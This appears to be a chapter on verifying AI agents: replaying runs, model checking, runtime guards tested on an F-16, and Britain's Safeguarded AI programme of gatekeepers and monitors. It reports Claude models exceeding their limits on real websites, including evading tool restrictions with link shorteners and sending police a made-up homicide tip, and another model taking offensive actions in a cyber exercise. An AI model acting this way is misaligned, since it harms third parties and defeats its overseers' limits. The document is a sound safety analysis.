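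Adding the same numbers in different groups can change which token a model picks, because of rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits, and a token's score is the sum of 100 and seven copies of 0.4. If one core adds them in order, each 0.4 is lost to rounding and the total is 100. If two cores add four numbers each, the first gets 100, the second gets 1.6, and the total rounds to 102. A rival token with a score of 101 is chosen in the first case but not the second. Every later token depends on that choice, so the two texts can become very different.

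Thinking Machines, an AI company, asked the model Qwen3-235B to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of 0. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they diverged: 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

The fix is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. With this change, all 1,000 texts were identical, but the software runs more slowly. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 seconds with a first version of the fix and 42 seconds after some improvement. The company had put little effort into optimising the fix, so the slowdown could shrink further.

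Even with the fix, results can differ between types of processor or versions of the software. To replay the Oslo booking, an investigator would therefore need the exact model, software, hardware and settings, any random numbers, the full prompt and every original tool result, since searching for flights again would return today's prices.

### Replays and reasons

An exact replay confirms that the same model and prompt produce the same flight booking. It doesn't show whether the price, the arrival time or the flight's place in the list determined the choice. Nor does it show that the choice was sensible, since a biased choice can be replayed just as exactly. The replay also reproduces the written reasoning word for word, including any reason that had no effect on the choice.

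Repeatable runs are still useful for finding causes, because they let an investigator change one thing and keep everything else the same. The investigator could reverse the order of the flights and run the agent again. If the agent then made a different booking, the new order would have to be the cause, whereas on an ordinary server other users' requests could also explain the change. Such tests help turn a replayable record into the kind of causal account that was partly missing after the Tempe crash.

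In September 2026 Anthropic used this kind of edit to examine an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 had taken offensive actions during a cybersecurity exercise. The model might have believed it was in a simulation, so researchers changed the transcript to make it clearer that its surroundings were real. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real-world harm but still took offensive actions. Mistaking the real world for a simulation is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

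### Querying a model in every state it can reach

Replays and edits concern decisions that an agent has already made. To work out its behaviour in advance, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, treat the language model as a policy and apply model checking, as researchers did with BDI agents. They need a small, complete description of the task as a Markov decision process, the framework behind the ACAS X table. Their method works as follows:

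1. Start from the initial state and describe it in a prompt.
2. Ask the model for an action, and use a default if the reply contains no valid one.
3. Look up every state that the action could lead to, with its probability.
4. Repeat for each new state until none are left.
5. Give the resulting map to a model checker called Storm, which calculates the exact probability of a bad outcome.

The method does not require analysing the network's weights, so it avoids the difficulty that limits verifiers such as α,β-CROWN. The researchers tested it on three tasks. A taxi has to reach a petrol station before it runs out of fuel. A player has to cross a frozen lake of 16 squares without falling into a hole, but moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. A trader has to increase its capital without going bankrupt. The table gives the probability of failure for five small language models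 and for a neural network trained on each task by trial and error.

| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Player falls into the water | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0% | 98% | No result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 97% | 15% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 100% | 96% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Network trained on the task | 0% | 18% | 0% |

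Mistral's perfect safety score on the frozen lake is misleading because its policy never reaches the goal. The policy could reach only 4 squares, and any route to the goal crosses at least 7. The number of possible moves between those 4 squares matches that of a player that always tries to go up and slides along the top edge.

The largest map the researchers completed for a language model had 691 states. Almost all of the time was spent waiting for the models' replies. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, took more than four hours on the 17 states of the frozen lake.

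The guarantee also depends on the model giving the same reply to the same prompt. The researchers ensured this by fixing the random seeds on their own machine, but a busy server could give different replies. Changing the prompt's wording creates a different policy that would need a new check. The policies are also memoryless, so each decision depends only on the current state, whereas an ordinary agent reads its whole history, which can contain any text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible messages of just 20 tokens, so nobody can query an email assistant in every state it might reach.

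*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, August 2026), a survey of 38 studies, found no approach that is sound, complete and scalable while also capturing what the requirements mean and leaving the agent useful. Monitoring agents as they run is the most mature way of enforcing rules, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences.

Writing the specification is also a bottleneck. On one benchmark, when language models translated ordinary language into a formal planning language, only 25 to 34 per cent of the translations had the right meaning. Dantas and colleagues give most of the field's main findings their lowest certainty rating because each rests on one or two studies in a narrow area, so these figures may change a lot.

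### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four types of behaviour by Claude models working on real websites without such guarantees. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

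Claude Haiku 4.5 had been told to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted a false tip through a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model claimed to recall seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Like the written rules for the Warsaw airliner, these instructions missed an important case, because they did not rule out submitting forms.

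The model sent the tip on 18 July. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The decision was easy to trace once someone looked, because Anthropic could quote the instructions and the message, and the police had their own copy. But a record helps only if a person or a program reads it in time, and an agent working through random web pages can produce far more text than its developers will read. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

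## Guards that check each action, from a fighter jet to the Safeguarded AI programme

A runtime guard checks each proposed action before it takes effect and replaces any that it can't show to be safe. A guard with a rule against submitting forms would have stopped the model from sending the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which a complete record of the tip didn't do. The controller that proposes the actions can be a neural network, a language model or a person. As with the judge that Melo and colleagues propose, engineers don't have to analyse the controller, only the guard and the machine it protects.

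A guard for a web agent can be as simple as a list of forbidden commands. Moving machines are harder to guard, because an action that looks harmless now can make a collision unavoidable a few seconds later.

### How a barrier function limits speed

A control barrier function, *h*, sums up the state of a machine in one number. The machine is safe as long as *h* is at least zero. To keep *h* from dropping below zero, the guard limits how fast it can fall:

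dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which *h* changes, and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. When *h* is large, it may fall quickly, but the permitted rate of fall approaches zero as *h* does.

Suppose a robot is driving straight at a wall and must stay at least 10 metres away. We can set *h* to the gap minus 10. If the robot's speed is *v*, the gap shrinks at the rate *v*, so dh/dt = −v and the rule becomes

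v ≤ α × (gap − 10)

With a gap of 30 metres and α = 0.5 per second, the robot may go no faster than 0.5 × (30 − 10) = 10 m/s. If the controller requests 6 m/s, the guard lets the command through, but it reduces a request for 14 m/s to 10 m/s. The limit is 5 m/s at a gap of 20 metres and 1 m/s at 12 metres, and at 10 metres the robot must stop.

To prove that this works, we multiply *h* by e^(αt). The product changes at the rate e^(αt) × (dh/dt + αh), which the rule never allows to be negative. The product therefore never falls, and

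h(t) ≥ h(0) × e^(−αt)

In the example, *h* is always at least 20e^(−0.5t), which approaches zero but never reaches it. The proof doesn't depend on what the controller requests, so it holds for any controller.

It assumes that the robot can change speed immediately. A robot that follows the limit down from 10 m/s has to brake at 5 m/s² at first. If it can brake at only 2 m/s², it needs 25 metres to stop and ends up 5 metres from the wall. The guard also has to check often enough, because a robot moving at 10 m/s would hit the wall if three seconds passed between checks.

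Designers can allow for weak brakes by subtracting the stopping distance from *h*. This is easy for a robot moving in a straight line. Finding a suitable *h* is much harder for an aircraft, which also turns, climbs and rolls, with limits on how quickly it can do each.

### A guard on a fighter jet

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, solved this problem by having the guard simulate an escape. They tested it in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter that the US Air Force uses to try out new flight software. Over five flights from Edwards Air Force Base, a pilot on board deliberately tried to break the limits the guard was enforcing. As far as the researchers know, this was the first use of a control barrier function on a full-size aeroplane.

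The guard needs a model of how the aircraft moves, a list of limits and a backup manoeuvre, which here is a level 180-degree turn. It repeats these steps throughout the flight:

1. Simulate what would happen if the aircraft began the backup turn now.
2. Find the smallest margin, *m*, to any limit during that turn. If the turn would break a limit or not finish in time, *m* is negative.
3. Calculate the backup's share of control, λ = e^(−βm), where β is a positive number that the designers choose. If *m* is zero or less, λ is 1.
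4. Send the aircraft the command (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command.

With β = 1, a margin of 3 gives the backup 5 per cent of the control and a margin of 0.5 gives it 61 per cent. The aircraft can't leave the safe region without first reaching its edge, where *m* is 0. At that point the guard flies the backup turn alone, and the simulation has already shown that the turn breaks no limit. This method gives the same guarantee as the rule about dh/dt but avoids the slow calculation of how *m* depends on every variable in the aircraft's state.

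The limits covered altitude, a geofence (a vertical boundary the aircraft must not cross) and the load factor (the force the pilot feels, in multiples of gravity, or g).

| Limits | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | Commands stayed within the limits, but the measured load went over by fractions of a g |
| Altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet (5,700 and 6,900 m) | Tried to fly through the ceiling, then the floor | The aircraft stayed between them, with some bouncing near the limits |
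| Geofence | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft turned parallel to the fence and stayed outside it |
| Geofence and altitude floor | Flew at both in a shallow dive | The aircraft banked to about 60 degrees and pulled up |
| Geofence, altitude floor and load factor | Made several attempts, in one test over ten minutes | The fence and floor held, with slight overshoots in load |

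Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test scenarios as successes, even though the load factor briefly exceeded its limits. They had modelled the aircraft's response to a command as a simple delay, but the real aircraft overshoots a little. Setting the command limit slightly below 4 g would fix this.

The model also treats the aircraft as a single point that always flies exactly where its nose is pointing, and it ignores wind. The guarantee applies to this simplified aircraft, though the researchers point to theory that could extend it to the real one. The flights are good evidence that the model was close enough in the conditions tested, but 14 scenarios can't rule out a rare combination of conditions in which the model is wrong.

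In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly. The model had no equation for airspeed and none of the limits covered it, so the guard was not set up to prevent this. An aircraft that becomes too slow can stall, which is as dangerous as flying below an altitude floor. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and on the angle at which the wings meet the air.

They had reasons to want the tests to succeed, since Singletary runs a company that develops safety software for robots and the Air Force paid for the research. But they published the overshoots, the bouncing and the loss of speed along with the successes. The pilot could switch the guard off, and did so at the end of one test, whereas the crew at Warsaw could not override their computers. The theorem would apply equally to an AI pilot, although the tests did not include one.

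### From aircraft to AI in general

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose building similar protection around advanced AI. The paper has 17 authors, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They argue that testing can't provide enough confidence in a dangerous system. For example, OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Their alternative has three parts:

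- An environment model, which they call a world model, describes what would happen in the world as a result of the AI's output.
- A safety specification defines which of those outcomes are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification if the model is right. This may be a proof that covers every input or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

On the F-16, the equations of motion were the environment model, the limits were the specification, and the theorem about blending provided the guarantee. This approach doesn't require anyone to understand how the AI itself works.

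The specification is much harder to write for more general systems. An example in *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) requires the probability to stay below 1 in 10,000 that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Somebody still has to define "harmed" mathematically. An AI in charge of an electricity grid would also meet this specification if it let a preventable blackout happen, because the people affected would have suffered anyway if it had done nothing.

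Dalrymple and colleagues rank environment models by how much safety they would provide. A simulator that is an unexplained neural network ranks near the bottom. Models that human experts have fully checked rank higher, and models proved consistent with the laws of physics rank higher still. Designers can mix these levels in one system, for example by using an exact model of a sensor and a much looser one of the people nearby.

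They also show how an unreliable model weakens a guarantee. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A proof that covers *n* steps in the model then gives a probability of safety in the real world of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 1 in 1,000, this is about 90 per cent over 100 steps but 37 per cent over 1,000. A guarantee of 99 per cent over 1,000 steps would require the model to be wrong no more than about once in 100,000 steps.

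One way to limit the problem is to verify only a few steps at a time. Dalrymple describes a design in which a checker must approve each action before the AI carries it out. The checker tests whether a simple backup controller could still return the system to safety after the action. If the check fails or runs out of time, the backup takes over. The previous check showed that the backup can recover from the current state, so repeating these short proofs protects the system for as long as it runs. Unlike the F-16's guard, this one switches between controllers instead of blending their commands.

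### The "only path" argument

Tegmark and Omohundro, who also helped write the 2024 paper, make much stronger claims in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They think proof is the only way to be sure of controlling an AI more intelligent than people. However intelligent it is, it can't prove something false or do something impossible. Proofs are also easy to check. One program that checks proofs covering most of mathematics is only 300 lines long. People could therefore let an AI write both the code and its proof, as long as they didn't let it write the checker.

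Tegmark and Omohundro want to apply this to hardware as well. Secure chips would refuse to run any program that arrived without a proof of safety, and DNA synthesis machines, drones and chip factories would make similar checks before acting. They write that if terrorists used AI to design a virus, provably safe infrastructure could stop the attack at every stage. They expect society to rely on ordinary verified code rather than neural networks. AI would discover useful methods, and other AI tools would translate them into that code. The loose guarantees for small transformers show that this is still far away.

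"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" bases its case for "only" on Gödel's completeness theorem. Under this theorem, if a statement is true in every situation that satisfies some axioms, it can be proved from those axioms. The paper's argument is that, because computers have a finite number of states, a safety property with no proof must be possible to violate, and a hostile AI may find the way to do it.

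This is correct for a machine that the axioms describe completely. But engineers usually know only that they haven't found a proof. One may exist that is too long for anyone to find, in which case the machine is safe but nobody can show it. If the axioms describe the machine's surroundings only loosely, the violation may also require surroundings that never occur. The argument gives a good reason to prefer systems with proofs, but it doesn't show that systems without them will fail.

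### Can the environment model be good enough?

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the speaker objects that the three-part framework hasn't solved the problem but has "just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the model matches the world, and the speaker would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. Smith made a similar objection to program proofs in 1985, but the stakes are higher when the program might be more capable than its users.

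A detailed online critique of both papers illustrates this point with the Perseverance rover. Engineers used formal verification on the computers that landed it on Mars. This could rule out certain design errors, but it didn't cover the physical landing or a broken transistor. By one analysis, computing and software failures account for about a fifth of the risk of a Mars mission, so eliminating them would still leave about four fifths. No one has proved that a self-driving car won't crash either, despite years of effort and strong commercial incentives.

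One of the 2024 paper's authors replied that the model has to be sound rather than exact, meaning that the possibilities it allows must include whatever happens in the world. Suppose a person might walk towards the robot in the earlier example at up to 3 m/s. The gap between them could then close at *v* + 3, so at 30 metres the guard limits the robot to 7 m/s. This limit is safe wherever the person decides to go, so the guard doesn't need a model of the person's mind.

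The reply is right in principle, but a sound model can be too cautious to use. If the designers had to allow for something approaching at 10 m/s, the robot could not move forward at all from 30 metres away. Critics doubt that anyone can find limits on human behaviour or the economy that are both true and tight enough to let an AI do useful work. The author's own example of a successful simple model is a table tennis robot whose simulation uses three springs to imitate the soft rubber on the bat. That model has no proven limit on its error.

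The author also proposed monitoring the world while the system runs and switching to a backup if events differ from what the model predicts. This would catch many errors, but the backup also depends on a model. The F-16's escape turn was safe according to the same equations as the rest of the system, so if those equations were badly wrong, switching to the turn might not help.

One of the 2023 paper's authors defended models on different grounds, arguing that physicists know the basic laws behind everyday events and that each branch of engineering has simplified models and design rules that work. The author added that engineers can design a system so that its safety is easy to prove, which avoids the undecidability of arbitrary programs. Others replied that nobody derives practical models from basic physics, and that scientists rely on measurements to choose their approximations even for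 something as familiar as freezing water. The models can still be useful, but confidence in them comes from testing, as it did on the F-16.

A model also needs data on the initial state of whatever it simulates. The critique points out that mapping one millionth of a human brain in 2024 produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so nobody will soon have a complete description of a person to use in a simulation. The reply is that only exact predictions need exact data. If the robot's sensor measures a gap of 30 metres but may be wrong by 2 metres, the guard can assume 28 and limit the speed to 9 m/s. This reply is convincing where a small error in the data causes a small error in the result. It fails for chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow quickly, and the author agrees that the approach doesn't suit them.

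Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines to make only sequences that are safe for people. According to the critique, knowing what a new virus would do would require simulating it in a whole human body over years. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a person has about 36 trillion cells.

One author replied with a suggestion to check only whether any protein made from the sequence could help a virus enter a human cell. This calculation is far smaller. It would wrongly block some useful gene therapies, which is acceptable for the sake of caution, but it would miss other routes to harm, such as DNA inserted into cells with gene-editing tools. The other author said that a biosafety board could list the permitted sequences, and the proof would cover only whether the machine can make anything else. That is realistic to prove, but it gives up the stronger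 claim, because the board would decide what is safe without a proof.

A buyer would still need to know that the machine in the laboratory matches the design covered by the proof, with no hidden changes or manufacturing faults. Cryptographic signatures can show which design a proof covers, but confirming that the machine matches that design requires physical inspection or tamper-resistant hardware.

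Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated much of this. They argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that an environment model at least puts them in writing. This is their best answer, since others can check written assumptions. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, an accurate model must be possible. This argument is weaker because an attacker may need to understand only one vulnerability, while the guard's model has to cover all of them.

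Some harms are hard to specify even when everything is software. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. Proving that it will never trigger an unknown bug in a stranger's database is much harder, because the specification would have to describe every system the program might contact. Similarly, a web agent's guard can easily enforce "never submit a form", but not "never mislead the police". The author who defended sound models accepts that the approach is unsuitable for chatbots, and recommends it for areas like electricity grids and supply chains, where the science is well understood.

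### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of ambitious research, is spending £59 million on a programme to develop some of these ideas, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, set out the original plan in February 2024. The central idea was a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would work out the consequences of another AI's actions and ensure that the other AI stayed within agreed limits. Advanced models would help scientists write the environment model, search for proofs and train a controller that was easier to verify. A small verified program would then check the proofs.

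Dalrymple wanted to demonstrate this in at least one narrow area, such as balancing an electricity grid, and to outperform existing methods. He also wanted competing countries and companies to agree to use the most powerful AI systems only behind gatekeepers. He calculated that they might agree if gatekeepers could make powerful AI safe within 15 years and, in the meantime, provide more than 5 per cent of the economic value of unrestricted AI. These figures are rough because they come from a simplified game-theory model.

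In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA ended its search for a team to run the machine-learning part of the programme. It had planned to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation for this work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought AI companies would soon develop many of the necessary abilities anyway, and that he would probably have rejected all the applicants.

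Ammann, who now directs the programme, moved the £18 million to software tools, as she explains in *Safeguarded AI*, a new version of the plan from May 2026. One reason she gives is the speed of AI progress. The other is that an international agreement to use gatekeepers in time has become less likely, so the programme now tries to make society more resilient to AI.

| Part of the 2024 plan | Original aim | Position in May 2026 |
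|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Languages and software for writing models and specifications and checking proofs | Larger, with the £18 million, and renamed "tooling" |
| Machine learning | Train AI to build models and find proofs, and produce a controller with proven safety limits | Cancelled |
| Applications | Show that a gatekeeper works in an important physical system | Widened to include software on its own, starting with cybersecurity |

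ARIA stopped before anyone had tried to build a full gatekeeper, so the cancellation isn't evidence that gatekeepers don't work. But it leaves the most important claim about them untested. The machine-learning teams were supposed to show that a learned controller could have proven safety limits and still perform better than an unverified one. Ammann's plan still allows for a main controller with a monitor and a verified backup, but as one of many possible applications. The programme ends in late 2027.

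Cybersecurity suits formal methods better than most of the areas in the original plan, because much of a program's environment is other software, which engineers can describe more exactly than a crowd or a climate. There is also a precedent in HACMS, a project in which the US defence research agency DARPA built computer systems from verified components, including a small operating-system core called seL4, and had experts attack them. According to Ammann, the components held up under sustained attack on real machines, including a helicopter with people on board. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly communicate over the internet.

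The new focus is further from the original problem. A verified firewall limits what attackers, human or AI, can do to a power station, but it doesn't limit what an AI inside does with the controls it already has. One critic argued that better software security is welcome but isn't really an AI safety plan. Others replied, fairly, that it would help prevent powerful models from being stolen and misused, though that is a different danger.

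### When proofs become cheap

The programme now depends on AI to do most of the verification. People have always found this work slow, as the metro engineers did, and the amount of it has tended to grow faster than the systems being verified.

AI has improved quickly at formal proof. Tegmark and Omohundro cite one system that could prove 56.5 per cent of the theorems in a large mathematical library in 2020, and another that could prove 82.6 per cent in 2022. On miniF2F, a harder set of competition problems, the best success rate rose from 26 to 63 per cent in the year to January 2025. These results are for mathematics, where somebody has already written down exactly what to prove.

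AI can also produce large amounts of ordinary code. Ammann cites a 2026 test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a job estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. She thinks the ability to check such code has not kept up with the ability to write it. ARIA's tools are meant to close this gap by letting many AI agents work on a proof in parallel and storing a theorem only after a checker accepts it. Dalrymple adds that AI companies could use the same checker in training. A proof has to cover every case, whereas a model can sometimes pass a set of tests by exploiting gaps between them.

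A proof has to cover every case, but only those in the specification. Suppose an AI agent has to write a firewall and prove that no message from an unauthorised address gets through. A firewall that blocks every message meets this specification, and the proof is very short. The specification can rule out this firewall by also requiring that messages from authorised addresses get through. But an attacker might still forge an authorised address, and the proof doesn't cover this because it assumes that addresses are genuine. Making AI better at finding proofs would not reveal the missing requirement or the mistaken assumption.

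As proofs become easier to produce, the specification therefore becomes the part that needs the most care. A team that spends years on a proof by hand thinks about the specification throughout and often finds errors in it. If an AI agent delivers the proof in an hour, nobody has to think about the specification again unless the process requires it. Ammann expects trust to become concentrated in "the specs and surrounding assumptions", and wants tools that show people surprising cases a specification allows. For the firewall, such a tool could show people the version that blocks everything so they can decide whether that was what they wanted.

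As another safeguard, ARIA's current call for cybersecurity projects requires teams to state their assumptions and the kinds of attack they are defending against. They work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team then attacks each verified system. The attackers are unlikely to break the proof itself, but they can try forged addresses and anything else the specification doesn't cover.

AI can help write specifications too, but a proof checker would not detect anything the AI left out. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of this step, with help from AI. Ammann acknowledges that how much the programme can rely on AI still depends on how trustworthy the models are.
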